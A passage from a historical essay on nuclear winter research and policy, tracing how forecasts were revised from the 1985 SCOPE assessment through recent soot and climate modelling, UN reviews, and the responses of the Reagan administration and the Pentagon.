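It is harder to tell how much Soviet scientists improved the text as reviewers. Golitsyn had argued that warm smoke above cold ground would suppress storms and so keep the smoke aloft. SCOPE's summary contains the same reasoning, but American modelers had also found this effect. The title page lists Golitsyn and Aleksandrov as collaborators, along with five others, but doesn't specify what each contributed.

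Soviet influence on the numbers was small. By MacCracken's estimate, the first Soviet runs had implied about 1,000 million tonnes of smoke, while SCOPE's upper limit was 150 million. This is to the project's credit, because a committee seeking diplomatic balance might have chosen a figure between the Soviet and Western ones.

The Soviet Academy mainly supplied legitimacy. White and his colleagues had thought its participation worth a year's delay. Western scientists wrote nearly all of the report, but with the Academy involved, nobody could call it a purely American product. Skryabin's name appears under the foreword with those of the other eight steering committee members, which put the Academy's authority behind a forecast with a mild winter case, wide uncertainties and about a seventh of the smoke implied by the first model from the Academy's own Computing Center.

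## How later studies revised the joint findings

The SCOPE assessment has held up better than most of the forecasts it reviewed. By 1990 scientists expected a summer war to cool the northern continents by about half as much as TTAPS had predicted. Since 2007, however, climate modelers have found that less extreme cooling could last for years instead of months. The amount of soot that burning cities would produce is still the biggest unknown, as it was in 1985.

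### Why the forecasts became milder

General circulation models included the winds and ocean heat that TTAPS lacked, which limited the cold over land. According to the United Nations' *Study on the climatic and other global effects of nuclear war* (1988), the first three-dimensional runs typically fixed the smoke in place and ignored its removal by rain. They also left out the light that smoke scatters and its effect on the infrared heat leaving the ground. Later models let the smoke move and included all of these effects. Rain cleared much of the low smoke, which made the forecasts milder. The smoke's movement had partly the opposite effect, because sunlight lifted some of it out of reach of the rain.

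Thompson and Schneider's *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986) brought the milder results to a wide audience. The two worked at NCAR, where Aleksandrov had learned climate modeling, and published in Foreign Affairs, which had carried Sagan's essay. In their summer simulations, land in the northern middle latitudes cooled by roughly 10 °C on average, about a third of the fall in the TTAPS baseline. They thought "nuclear fall" described this better than "nuclear winter". They considered the chance of a global apocalypse vanishingly small and saw no plausible threshold above which severe effects would suddenly begin.

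Even so, a drop of 10 °C in July could destroy a rice crop. It was also close to the fall of 8 to 10 °C that the Moscow model had shown after Stenchikov and Carl corrected it. Modelers in Boulder and Moscow therefore agreed again, this time without relying on a tripled absorption figure.

Estimates of the smoke were falling too. Joyce Penner of Livermore showed that the early studies had assumed too much fuel per square metre. Another American group, led by Small, examined a representative set of targets in detail and estimated that a major attack on the United States would produce 40 million tonnes of smoke, a third of it sooty smoke from oil, gas and coal. In 1988 the UN's experts still found a worldwide total of 150 million tonnes credible, but put it in the upper part of the range.

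New measurements showed that carbon particles absorb at least twice as much light per gram as some earlier studies had assumed, including the American academy's 1985 report. Half as much soot blocks the same amount of sunlight if it absorbs twice as much per gram, so the lower smoke estimates probably softened the forecasts less than the better climate models did.

Turco added a reason to worry about small nuclear wars. By his figures, about 200 sites held two-thirds of the world's petrochemical stocks. Under ideal conditions, a few hundred small or medium warheads with a combined yield of a few megatons could ignite those stocks and produce enough black smoke to affect the climate.

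### The joint reviews of 1986 to 1988

No Soviet scientist had been a lead author of the SCOPE volumes, but that changed in later reviews, mostly because of Golitsyn. The World Climate Research Programme, which ICSU ran with the World Meteorological Organization, reviewed the hypothesis twice. Golitsyn wrote the first review with the American meteorologist Norman Phillips in 1986 and the second with MacCracken, one of the sharpest critics of the Moscow model, in 1987. Both times the programme's scientific committee upheld the prediction that fires producing 100 to 200 million tonnes of smoke would cause serious temperature changes in the following weeks.

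SCOPE-ENUWAR also continued, and held workshops in Bangkok in February 1987, Geneva that November and Moscow in March 1988. The participants supported the 1985 findings and started new work on particular countries' farming systems, the behavior of smoke, and radiation, which the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident had made more pressing.

The scientists in Bangkok also agreed on three standard amounts of smoke for testing the climate's response. These would let through about 60%, 10% and 1% of normal sunlight, averaged over the Northern Hemisphere. For a simple beam of sunlight from overhead, the three cases correspond to optical depths of roughly 0.5, 2.3 and 4.6. American scientists had been asking since 1983 for the two countries' models to be run on the same inputs, and modelers everywhere now had a common set.

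In 1988 Turco and Golitsyn published a status report, *Global Effects of Nuclear War*, in the magazine Environment. The American meteorologist Thomas Malone wrote in a letter to The Scientist the next year that the report had reviewed and reaffirmed the SCOPE findings. Since both men had worked on SCOPE's first volume, their agreement with it adds little evidence. The report mattered more diplomatically, because a Soviet and an American scientist were now signing the same account as equal authors.

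### The United Nations study

The UN General Assembly asked for its own study in December 1985, but a UN financial crisis delayed the work by a year. The Secretary-General then appointed eleven experts, each based in a different country. Henry Nix of the Australian National University chaired the group. Golitsyn came from the Soviet Union, Malone from the United States and the meteorologist Ye Duzheng from China. The others included a Swedish medical scientist, a rice specialist working in Manila and a Japanese professor from a law faculty. Britain and France, the other two declared nuclear powers, had no member.

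Some of the eleven were new to the subject, so the group was less insular than SCOPE's had been. But they learned it largely from contributors to the earlier assessments. They met with Crutzen, Turco, MacCracken, Harwell and Svirezhev, and held one session in Geneva alongside a SCOPE-ENUWAR workshop. To show that earlier criticisms did not undermine the main conclusion, they cited the review by MacCracken and Golitsyn, who was himself one of the eleven.

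The group adopted its report by consensus in April 1988. The group avoided the term "nuclear winter" where it could, because freezing conditions would not cover most of the planet. For a summer war, it expected average temperatures over the middle latitudes of the continents to fall 5 to 20 °C below normal within two weeks, with larger drops far from the sea and local frosts. A major war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly.

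Reduced rainfall had become almost as great a concern as cold. A week before the United Nations group's last session, MacCracken told the Moscow workshop that in Livermore's latest simulations, rainfall over land in the low and middle northern latitudes fell to a fifth of normal during the first weeks. Other models showed the summer monsoon failing even with moderate amounts of smoke. The United Nations group also raised the estimate of ozone loss to about 50%, from SCOPE's 10 to 30%, because hot smoke in the stratosphere would speed up the reactions that destroy ozone.

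The experts also had better evidence from real smoke. Golitsyn and others now estimated that the Siberian fires of 1915 had produced 20 to 40 million tonnes of smoke over about 50 days and had cooled several weather stations by several degrees, whereas Goure had written that average temperatures did not seem to have changed appreciably. In 1987, smoke from forest fires was trapped in California valleys, and Robock found that daytime highs there stayed more than 15 °C below normal for a week. These cases confirm that thick smoke quickly cools the ground beneath it, but they cannot show how much soot a burning city would produce or how long the soot would stay in the air.

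The group said there was "conclusive" evidence that a major nuclear war would carry a high risk of global environmental disruption. This wording is careful, because the group could be sure that the risk was high without being sure what would happen.

On 7 December 1988 the General Assembly voted 145 to none, with nine abstentions, to commend the study to its members, according to the United Nations' *Review of the implementation of the recommendations and decisions* (1988). The Assembly asked governments for their views by the following September. The United Nations' *Climatic effects of nuclear war, including nuclear winter* (1989) prints all the replies that had arrived by then. They came from Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Egypt, Finland and Poland, and none came from a nuclear power.

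In their replies, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Poland, all Soviet allies, called for disarmament or praised efforts toward it. Only Finland questioned the science. It wrote that the most pessimistic estimates, especially those in the chapter on ecosystems and farming, lacked a solid scientific basis, though it thought grave effects were probable. Egypt suggested that the Secretary-General track new research and report back. The UN did not appoint another group to study the whole subject until 2025.

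Malone declared in 1989 that SCOPE had resolved the scientific question and that the UN's acceptance "without dissent" had resolved the political one. He did not mention the nine abstentions, and the vote commended the study without committing anyone to act on it.

### The 1990 reappraisal and the Kuwait fires

The five TTAPS scientists revised their forecast in Science in January 1990. *Nuclear winter theorists pull back* (Browne, 1990) reported that they now expected a less severe drop in temperature. For the amounts of soot they considered most likely, land in the northern middle latitudes would cool by an average of 10 to 20 °C in midsummer, and by as much as 35 °C in places. This was much closer to SCOPE's forecast than to their own of 1983. They kept the hypothesis and gave more weight than before to the loss of monsoons and ozone. According to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory,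 a study by Steven Ghan in the early 1990s followed the effects for longer and found parts of the ocean still up to 5 °C colder than normal twenty months after the smoke went up.

In early 1991, at the end of the Gulf War, retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait, creating a large outdoor test of oil smoke. Sagan and Turco had warned that smoke from such fires might rise high enough to damage harvests in South Asia. The smoke did not rise that high, and Sagan later listed the forecast among his mistakes.

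Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke flew through the smoke that spring and published their measurements in Science in 1992. The smoke absorbed 75 to 80% of the sunlight in parts of the Persian Gulf region, but they concluded that its global effects were probably insignificant. The fires emitted fewer particles than expected, and the smoke was less black, did not rise high, and did not stay in the air for long.

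The fires were therefore a fair test of Sagan and Turco's forecast, which failed. They also showed that burning a large supply of oil does not guarantee that the smoke will lift itself into the stratosphere. But they were a poor test of nuclear winter, because each well burned as a separate fire in the desert, not as part of a firestorm, and the fires produced far less soot. Hobbs and Radke measured about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day. Even at that rate for nine months, the fires would have produced less than 1 million tonnes, compared with the 30 million in SCOPE's assessment.

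### From weeks of cold to years

Research on nuclear winter nearly stopped in 1994 and resumed in 2007. By then, modelers could simulate the atmosphere, ocean and sea ice together over many years. Alan Robock of Rutgers University used one of the new models with Luke Oman and Georgy Stenchikov. Stenchikov had built the Soviet model with Aleksandrov and later corrected it.

The study simulated the effects of 50 and 150 million tonnes of smoke in the upper air. With the larger amount, the global average temperature fell by 7 to 8 °C for several years and was still 4 °C below normal after a decade. Rainfall fell by 45%. The 7 to 8 °C figure is smaller than the 1980s figures for land, but it includes the oceans, which cool much less. Some of the same scientists repeated the work in 2019 with a different climate model and got consistent results.

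The cold lasts so long because sunlight lifts the soot into the stratosphere. SCOPE had few simulations of this in 1985, but by 1988 the UN group reported that perhaps a third to a half of the smoke could get that high.

Some direct evidence of the lifting now exists. Pengfei Yu and colleagues (2019) studied smoke that wildfires in western Canada sent into the stratosphere in 2017. It rose from 12 to 23 kilometres in two months, although only about 2% of it was black carbon, and satellites could still detect it after eight months. But it disappeared faster than a standard model predicted, because reactions in the stratosphere destroyed some of its organic matter. The Canadian smoke had started at 12 kilometres, while the Kuwaiti smoke stayed low. The comparison suggests that smoke can keep rising if a fire first pushes it high enough, but it doesn't show how high burning cities would push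 it.

Modelers also studied a war between India and Pakistan. In the 2007 scenario, each country exploded 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs, with a combined yield of little more than 1 Mt. In the model, the globe cooled by about 1.25 °C for years and rainfall fell by 10%. The cooling was slightly greater than after the Tambora eruption and lasted much longer. The war would use far fewer weapons than the 500 to 2,000 warheads that Sagan had suggested as a threshold, though its effects would not be a nuclear winter in the original sense.

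### How much soot, and how high

Most of these climate simulations begin with smoke already high in the air. In several of the studies, the modelers assumed that each bomb would burn 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima, and estimated the fuel from the number of people living in that area. They then placed the smoke near the top of the troposphere. Agreement between these studies therefore cannot confirm the amount of smoke, just as the Soviet and American agreement of 1983 could not.

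In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, tried to calculate the earlier steps by simulating a fire and its plume in detail. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory compares their study with an earlier one by Michael Mills, Toon, Robock and another colleague, which used the same war scenario and climate model. Mills's group had found a cooling of 1.1 °C in the first year, growing to 1.6 °C after about five years. Reisner's group found that much less soot would reach the heights where it lasts. Their results showed modest climate changes for a few years and no nuclear winter.

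Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied that the fire Reisner's group had modeled was not typical of the mass fires that nuclear weapons would start in the crowded cities of India and Pakistan. They argued that with more fuel per square metre, the fires might merge into a firestorm and send much more smoke into the stratosphere.

A group at Livermore led by Benjamin Wagman then simulated the fires as well as the climate, varying the amount of fuel to see how high the smoke would go. The smoke in their simulations rose higher than in Reisner's and had a larger effect on the climate, but the effect faded sooner than in Mills's study. Their results fall between those of the other two studies, though this doesn't make them right. They show that the dispute is mainly about fuel and fire, which scientists could study by surveying buildings and burning test materials.

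The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, paid for both the Los Alamos and Livermore studies. Foundations and groups that favor disarmament paid for several of the studies that found severe effects. These funding sources do not show that anyone's calculations are wrong. But the Livermore study is especially useful because its results differed from those of the Los Alamos study even though the same agency paid for both.

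### The American academies and the new UN panel

In 2020 Congress ordered a new review, which the National Academies published in June 2025. The review committee had access to classified information and examined how to estimate the smoke, but it did no modeling of its own and did not forecast how cold it would get or how many people would starve. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, described scientists as divided on the subject.

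The National Academies committee set out four wars for others to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It judged climate modeling to be fairly robust, and knowledge of fires, ecosystems and human reactions to be much weaker. Past city fires may be poor guides, because building materials and fire safety have changed. Nobody knows how rubble would burn after the blast, or how much soot rain would remove. The committee recommended that American agencies have different groups run their models on the same range of inputs and compare the results. SCOPE's participants had agreed on a small version of this in Bangkok 38 years earlier.

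The UN has started its first broad study since 1988. Ireland and New Zealand proposed it in 2024. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, 144 states supported the resolution in committee. Russia, the United Kingdom and France voted against it, and the United States abstained, although both superpowers' academies had taken part in the joint assessment in the 1980s. China and eight NATO members voted in favor, according to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN.

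The General Assembly created the panel that December. According to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page by the UN's disarmament office, the Secretary-General chose its 21 experts from government nominations and a public call, and they serve in a personal capacity. They cover subjects from nuclear physics to economics. NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that the members elected Ana María Cetto of the National Autonomous University of Mexico and Andrew Haines of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine as co-chairs, and that the panel has an "extremely tight budget". Another member, Manvendra Dubey, works at Los Alamos, according to New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact*. The panel therefore includes a scientist from the laboratory that produced the most skeptical of the recent studies, even though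 the American government did not support the panel's creation.

The panel's full report is due in 2027, and its work so far has been preparatory. Cetto addressed a General Assembly committee in October 2025. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes the panel's consultation with governments and outside experts in New York in April 2026. The panel also had a session scheduled in Geneva for September. It has invited papers, including Existential Crunch's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, an overview of current research and open questions.

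### What remains of the 1985 conclusions

SCOPE's main conclusion, that more people would die of hunger than from the explosions, has survived because it never depended on a deep freeze. In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues combined simulations of climate, crops, livestock and fisheries, and estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. SCOPE had estimated one to a few billion deaths when the world's population was a little over half of today's.

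The newer figures have the same weakness as SCOPE's, because they depend on what people would do with the remaining food. Xia's group assumed that international food trade would stop. Speakers at a workshop described in Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) warned that today's closely connected supply chains could spread the damage from a war. They also noted that damage to fish stocks would limit how far seafood could make up for lost harvests.

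SCOPE was also right that soot was the central uncertainty, but the 1985 American report's much wider range has proved a better guide than SCOPE's to how large that uncertainty was. After forty years, specialists still disagree about whether the soot from a hundred burning city districts would cool the world for years or hardly at all.

The season of the war now seems to matter less than SCOPE thought. If smoke from a winter war stays in the stratosphere for years, it will still be there for the next two growing seasons. The National Academies note that past studies have found little difference between seasons, though the weather could still affect how fires start and how much smoke the rain removes.

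The war scenario SCOPE used is also out of date. It involved more than 12,000 warheads, while the largest of the four scenarios in the American report involves 2,000. However, the amount of soot would depend more on the targets than on the number of warheads.

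## What the findings changed in Washington

By 1985 the American government accepted that nuclear winter was possible, but it announced no change to its weapons, targeting or civil defense as a result. The finding affected what officials believed more than what they said or did. They mentioned it in public mainly to defend policies they already had, and their only clear new action was to fund a small research program.

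### What officials believed

Official interest began after scientists proposed in 1980 that dust from a meteor impact had killed off more than half of all species on Earth. According to Weinberger, this led to discussions at the National Academy of Sciences about whether dust from nuclear explosions could also change the climate. When a panel met there in April 1982, someone raised the newly discovered problem of smoke, and the panel recommended a full study. The Pentagon began paying for that study before most people had heard of the subject, and the study became the American report of December 1984.

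Scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory finished an internal study on 15 August 1983, eleven weeks before Sagan's group announced its results. Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024), a reprint of a National Security Archive article, describes the study. In its main scenario, 6,300 warheads explode with a total yield of 5,300 Mt, and the fires burn 13 billion tonnes of fuel. The smoke could block 90% or more of the sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere. Land there could cool by 5 to 10 °C on average, and by several times as much in the middle of continents. Rainfall over the cooled land would drop by 20 to 30%.

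The Livermore team assumed that the air would carry and shed smoke as it normally does. They wrote that this was "clearly not valid", but they had no better method. They also knew the TTAPS draft, so their study was not a blind check, and they described their results as in "qualitative accord" with it. Still, a weapons laboratory had little reason to exaggerate the danger. Teller, who had founded Livermore, looked for ways to refute TTAPS, but he still wrote in Nature that nuclear winter had "not been excluded".

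The Defense Nuclear Agency soon had its own program. Lunn's February 1984 briefing, *Global Effects of Nuclear War*, listed the program's aims, including a "reasonable predictive capability" for the effects of a large war. One of its charts labelled the cooling from smoke "atmospheric trauma". White House staff were following the subject too. The Reagan Library's *Nuclear Winter or the Effects of a Nuclear War* (2021), a guide to the president's papers, lists folders on nuclear winter in the files of his science adviser, George Keyworth, and of the National Security Council's directorate for European and Soviet affairs. The folder titles do not show what the staff concluded.

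By 1988 the government was also examining SCOPE's finding about hunger. CIRRPC, a federal committee on radiation research under the White House science office, had a panel review SCOPE's second volume. CIRRPC's *Review of SCOPE 28 Report on Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* (1988), as quoted by the National Security Archive, projected "severe disruption" of food production, processing and distribution.

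### A small research program

In February 1984 Keyworth asked for a plan to reduce the scientific uncertainties. The committee that drafted it included Toon and Pollack of the TTAPS team, Birks, and two scientists whose models gave milder results, MacCracken and Thompson. The White House science office approved the plan a year later, and the program began on 1 October 1985.

The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined the federal research program in *Nuclear Winter* (1986). Federal agencies had spent $3.5 million on the subject in fiscal year 1985. For 1986 the drafting committee offered options of $3.5 million, $7.5 million and $14 million, and it considered up to $50 million in new money over five years. The administration settled on $5.5 million from existing budgets, with $2.5 million each from the Defense and Energy departments and $0.5 million from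 the National Science Foundation.

Observing a single large fire from the air cost between $400,000 and $1 million, so the whole $2 million increase would have paid for two to five fires. The auditors found that scientists disagreed about whether this was the right research. Some wanted to start with cheap laboratory fires, and others doubted they could learn much about burning cities from forest fires. Even so, the administration left policy unchanged mainly because the science was too uncertain, and it chose a budget well below the middle option for reducing that uncertainty.

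The 1986 program also left out biology, and therefore the effects on food. An official at the White House science office told the auditors that policy assessments were four to five years away. When the office saw a draft of the audit, it complained that discussing policy at all gave the theory more validity than it deserved. It also asked the auditors to delete the funding options, but they kept both the options and the policy discussion.

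### Why a first strike might defeat itself

Much of the political interest in nuclear winter came from an argument that Sagan made in Foreign Affairs. For decades, each side had worried that the other might try to destroy its nuclear forces in a surprise attack. Sagan argued that smoke would now punish the attacker even if nobody fired back. The argument has five premises:

1. If more than a certain number of warheads explode, the smoke ruins harvests across the Northern Hemisphere. Sagan put this threshold at very roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads.
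2. An attacker needs more warheads than that to disarm the other side. The United States had about 1,050 land-based missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,400, and each also had dozens of bomber bases, ports and command posts. At two or three warheads per target, the attacker would use 2,200 to 4,500.
3. Enough of these targets are near cities or forests for the attack to start huge fires.
4. Winds carry the smoke back to the attacker's own country, within about ten days in Sagan's example.
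5. The leaders who could order the attack know all this and believe it.

If all five are true, a first strike amounts to national suicide. But the risk of retaliation already made a first strike extremely dangerous. Sagan himself expected 10 to 40% of the victim's missile silos to survive, along with most of its submarines at sea. The smoke therefore matters most to an attacker who expects the victim to surrender instead of retaliating.

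The third premise is doubtful for an attack on silos alone, because many American silos stand among farmland and brush. Weinberger cited Small and Bush's study of 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities, which found 30 times less smoke than TTAPS had assumed for a July attack and nearly 300 times less for a January one. The premise is more plausible for airfields, ports and command posts, many of which lie close to cities. The second premise might also fail if an attacker used fewer weapons. The Palomar Corporation, a consulting firm, warned the Defense Nuclear Agency in 1985 that nuclear winter could make a "decapitating attack" on command centers more tempting than one on missiles, because it would need far fewer warheads. The Los Angeles Times obtained the firm's study under the Freedom of Information Act and described it in *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*.

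Weinberger objected to the fifth premise. He wrote that the United States could not relax its defenses in the hope that fear of nuclear winter would restrain Moscow, because nobody could be sure what Soviet leaders expected or how they would act in a crisis. Sagan agreed that the danger could deter only leaders who knew about it, but he thought the Soviet scientists who had worked on the problem would make sure their leaders knew. The joint research therefore had a possible military value, because it let each side see that the other's experts took the danger seriously, though not whether the people who controlled the weapons did.

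### Sagan's cuts and the missing threshold

Sagan concluded that the United States and the Soviet Union should cut their arsenals by more than 90%, to a level that could not cause a nuclear winter. He estimated that the American arsenal had passed that level around 1953 and the Soviet arsenal around 1966. He thought that about a thousand warheads would still deter an attack, because governments had treated arsenals of about that size as a sufficient deterrent in the 1950s and 1960s.

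The size of the cut needed depends heavily on the threshold, which is uncertain. Sagan counted about 18,000 strategic warheads, so a 90% cut would leave 1,800, near the top of his range for the threshold. He also wrote that a prudent policy should assume a threshold below the bottom of that range, 500 warheads, which would require a cut of more than 97%.

Most of the scientists whom the General Accounting Office consulted, including some sympathetic to the theory, doubted that any such threshold number of warheads existed, because a count of warheads leaves out what burns and where the smoke goes. There is also no physical reason to expect a sudden jump, since the sunlight reaching the ground decreases smoothly as the amount of soot increases.

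Without a threshold, there is no special reason to choose Sagan's target of a thousand warheads, and no basis for promising that a world with fewer than 500 would be safe from climatic disaster. Much of his case for cuts still holds, though. If the damage grows gradually, every city that does not burn makes the outcome a little better, and SCOPE later found that crops could fail after a cooling of only a few degrees.

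A sharp and well-known threshold might even have been dangerous. An attacker could stay just below it and hope that the victim would not dare to push the total over, a strategy that would be riskier the vaguer the threshold was. Sagan thought the attacker would be taking a terrible gamble, because the victim could strike a few cities immediately or wait months for the smoke to clear and then retaliate in full.

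The auditors also recorded objections unrelated to smoke: deep cuts would be hard to verify, smaller arsenals might make nuclear or conventional war seem safer to start, and other countries might try to build up to superpower status. Sagan had raised the last objection himself, noting that France's planned arsenal would approach or exceed his threshold.

### The Pentagon's answer

In the defense authorization act for 1985, Congress required Weinberger to explain by 1 March what the findings meant for nuclear strategy, arms control and civil defense. In his 17-page report, he accepted that smoke from a major war could cool at least the middle latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere, but said nobody could predict by how much. He quoted a Pentagon science panel that considered months of freezing and no long-term effect on the climate equally possible.

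An NBC broadcast of 2 March, included in Retro Report's documentary on nuclear winter, announced that the Pentagon had accepted the theory as valid. This overstated the Pentagon's report, which left open the possibility of no lasting effect. In the same broadcast, Representative Timothy Wirth said that nuclear winter meant the United States should build fewer weapons.

Weinberger drew the opposite conclusion. The danger, he wrote, strengthened the case for the three policies the administration already had, which were deterrence, negotiated arms reductions and missile defense. He gave three main reasons why these were already reducing the risk to the climate:

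- In about twenty years the United States had cut the number of its weapons by 30% and their total yield by nearly three-quarters.
- American strategy did not deliberately target civilians.
- Even a single layer of missile defense might protect the climate better than any arms cut that Moscow was likely to accept.

The first of these is weaker than it sounds, because total yield is a poor predictor of how much soot is produced, as the 100 Mt scenario had shown. The second leaves out military and industrial targets inside cities. The General Accounting Office pointed out that the Pentagon had not explained how many such targets it would hit.

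Missile defense is the most interesting of the three, since a warhead destroyed in space starts no fires. Sagan had already argued in 1983 that even an excellent defense could let too many warheads through. Optimistic experts expected 5 to 30% of attacking missiles to get through, and most near-term estimates were 50 to 99%. If both sides fired all 18,000 strategic warheads, a 5% leak would still mean 900 explosions, within his threshold range for nuclear winter. He also expected each side to respond to the other's defenses by building more missiles. Weinberger argued instead that defenses would make missiles less valuable and so encourage both sides to give them up.

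Sagan and Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear policy, argued over the report at a House hearing on 14 March 1985. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*, Sagan said he would give it a D as a graduate student's paper, or a C minus if he was in a good mood. He complained that it used the findings to justify existing policy and ignored food, ecosystems and society. Perle called this a "shallow, demagogic policy pronouncement" and said he would not even give it an F.

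In the more important exchange, Sagan proposed that American and Soviet scientists study the danger together, and Perle refused because he thought Soviet scientists let politics taint their results. Yet Weinberger's Pentagon report had concluded that it was important for all the nuclear powers to share one understanding of the climate effects, and a joint study was the most direct way to reach one.

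Congress was dissatisfied and ordered a second report for March 1986. It also adopted a resolution that the president should propose a joint study to the Soviet government during arms talks, and bring in Britain, France and China later. The study would have covered the science and also the national security of both countries, a subject SCOPE had kept out of its report. The resolution only expressed an opinion, so the administration was free to ignore it.

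### Targets, warheads and shelters

The Palomar study shows how little nuclear winter had entered military planning by mid-1985. It reported that American planners did not consider how much smoke or dust a given target or warhead would produce. It suggested that small missiles with one warhead each might now be more useful than the MX, a large new missile that carried ten. It also warned that threats of limited nuclear strikes might stop being credible if such strikes could endanger the United States even when no bomb landed there. The Pentagon said the study did not represent official policy.

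The General Accounting Office found in March 1986 that the administration had changed no policy in response to nuclear winter. In *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* (1991), Rueter and Kalil noted that the Pentagon still wanted large weapons such as the MX and still planned to attack cities. Because war plans are secret, Rueter and Kalil could have missed smaller adjustments.

Weinberger suggested some future weapons, including highly accurate warheads and ones that would burrow into the ground before exploding and so start fewer fires. Sagan had predicted in 1983 that his findings would lead to calls for burrowing warheads. He warned that they would be ideal for a first strike, because an attacker could use thousands of them without risking a nuclear winter.

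Civil defense did not change either. The government's plans assumed that people evacuated from cities would need care for days or weeks, while Palomar thought they might need food, fuel and shelter for months. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which ran civil defense, told Weinberger that changing its policies would be impractical until the science was better developed. Later research made elaborate shelters look less necessary. *Nuclear Winter: Implications for civil defense* (1988), a technical report, concluded that people equipped for an ordinary January could survive the cold, and that the main danger was to food production. But that conclusion strengthened the case for storing food, as Palomar had recommended.

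### Old conclusions from new data

Rueter and Kalil reviewed the strategic debate and found that hawks and doves each used the new findings to support what they already believed. Hawks argued for limited nuclear options, modern weapons that would do less environmental harm, and missile defense. Doves argued for arms control, disarmament, or a strategy that relied only on the threat of mutual destruction. A smaller group, which Rueter and Kalil call the "pragmatic Center", was more flexible.

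This does not prove that either side ignored the evidence, because the findings made nuclear war look worse but could not show whether strong forces or smaller ones were more likely to prevent it. Someone who believed that only strong forces kept the peace could reasonably conclude, as Perle did, that they were even more necessary. It is more telling that people seldom gave up a policy because of the findings about smoke. For example, Weinberger could have accepted missile defense and still told planners to spare oil refineries inside cities.

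Analysts also proposed policies that did not fully fit either camp. Gertler's *Some policy implications of nuclear winter* (1985), a RAND Corporation paper, suggested that the United States might have to intervene more abroad to keep the peace between other nuclear-armed countries, and that it should pay attention to the Southern Hemisphere, which would supply most of the world's food after a war. Another RAND paper, Romero's *Nuclear winter* (1984), predicted that politics might interfere with sober thinking about policy and that more research might not settle the question.

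By the end of the decade, strategists had largely lost interest in nuclear winter. Rueter and Kalil list several prominent books on nuclear strategy from 1989 and 1990 that do not discuss it, including Weinberger's memoir of his years at the Pentagon. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory found in 2024 that government interest had stayed low even after scientists took up the subject again in the 2000s.

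### What Reagan said

Reagan spoke about nuclear winter in an interview on 11 February 1985, three weeks before Weinberger's report was due. A reporter had asked whether his missile defense would protect cities or only missile sites. According to the Reagan Library (1985) transcript, he answered that many reputable scientists believed a nuclear war could have no winner, "because we would wipe out the Earth as we know it". He said nuclear winter was "possible". He recalled a volcano in the 1800s that had brought snow in July, and asked what a whole nuclear exchange might do if one volcano could do that.

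Sagan had used the same "year without a summer" example in Foreign Affairs, so the scientists' case had evidently reached the president in some form. But Reagan used the example to argue for missile defense, and went on to say the missiles must not reach their targets. Retro Report's documentary presents the remark as evidence that nuclear winter affected Cold War strategy, but cuts the clip before he returns to missile defense. Reagan had announced his missile defense program in March 1983, seven months before Sagan's group announced its findings.

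### Other reasons for Reagan's change of tone

Reagan became noticeably more conciliatory toward Moscow in January 1984, soon after the nuclear winter findings became public. The order of events makes it unlikely that they were the main cause:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 November 1981 | Reagan proposes removing all intermediate-range missiles from Europe |
| 17 April 1982 | Reagan says a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" |
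| 23 March 1983 | Reagan announces the missile defense program |
| 10 October 1983 | Reagan watches an advance tape of *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas |
| 31 October 1983 | Sagan's group announces the nuclear winter findings |
| 7–11 November 1983 | NATO rehearses the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, which alarms some Soviet officials |
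| 18 November 1983 | Reagan describes in his diary a briefing on the American nuclear war plan |
| 20 November 1983 | ABC broadcasts *The Day After* |
| 16 January 1984 | Reagan gives a speech calling for talks and a world without nuclear arms |

Three weeks before Sagan's announcement, Reagan wrote in his diary that the film left him "greatly depressed". The war plan briefing came after the announcement, but it covered the direct effects of American and Soviet weapons. In his diary entry about the briefing, he wrote that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that Washington should assure them it did not intend one. The war scare may have reinforced this view, though historians disagree about how serious the Soviet alarm over Able Archer was and how soon Reagan learned of it.

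The historian Lawrence Wittner gives a broader explanation in Boston Review, based partly on interviews with Reagan's officials. He argues that antinuclear protest pushed the administration toward arms control from 1981 onward, both directly and through worried European allies and Congress. Congress paid for only 50 of the 200 MX missiles Reagan wanted. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, recalled that getting money for weapons required a credible arms control policy. Jack Matlock, who wrote the January speech, said he was told when he joined the White House staff some months earlier that the president had decided it was time to negotiate.

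Nuclear winter plays no part in Wittner's account, but it could have added to the public pressure he describes. After ABC showed *The Day After*, Sagan appeared in the network's panel discussion and compared the superpowers to two enemies in a room awash with gasoline, one holding 9,000 matches and the other 7,000. Viewers heard from the best-known advocate of the nuclear winter theory when they had just watched a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, so it is nearly impossible to separate the effect of the science from that of the film.

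## What the findings changed in Moscow

Soviet nuclear policy changed sharply soon after the nuclear winter findings, but probably for other reasons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the country from March 1985, later said that knowing about nuclear winter had been a "great stimulus" to act, and he may well have heard of it before he took power. But in the records of 1985 to 1987 that historians quote, he and his advisers mainly cited the economy, American missiles in Europe, missile defense and the Chernobyl accident. The findings may have deepened his dislike of nuclear weapons, but nobody has traced a particular decision to them.

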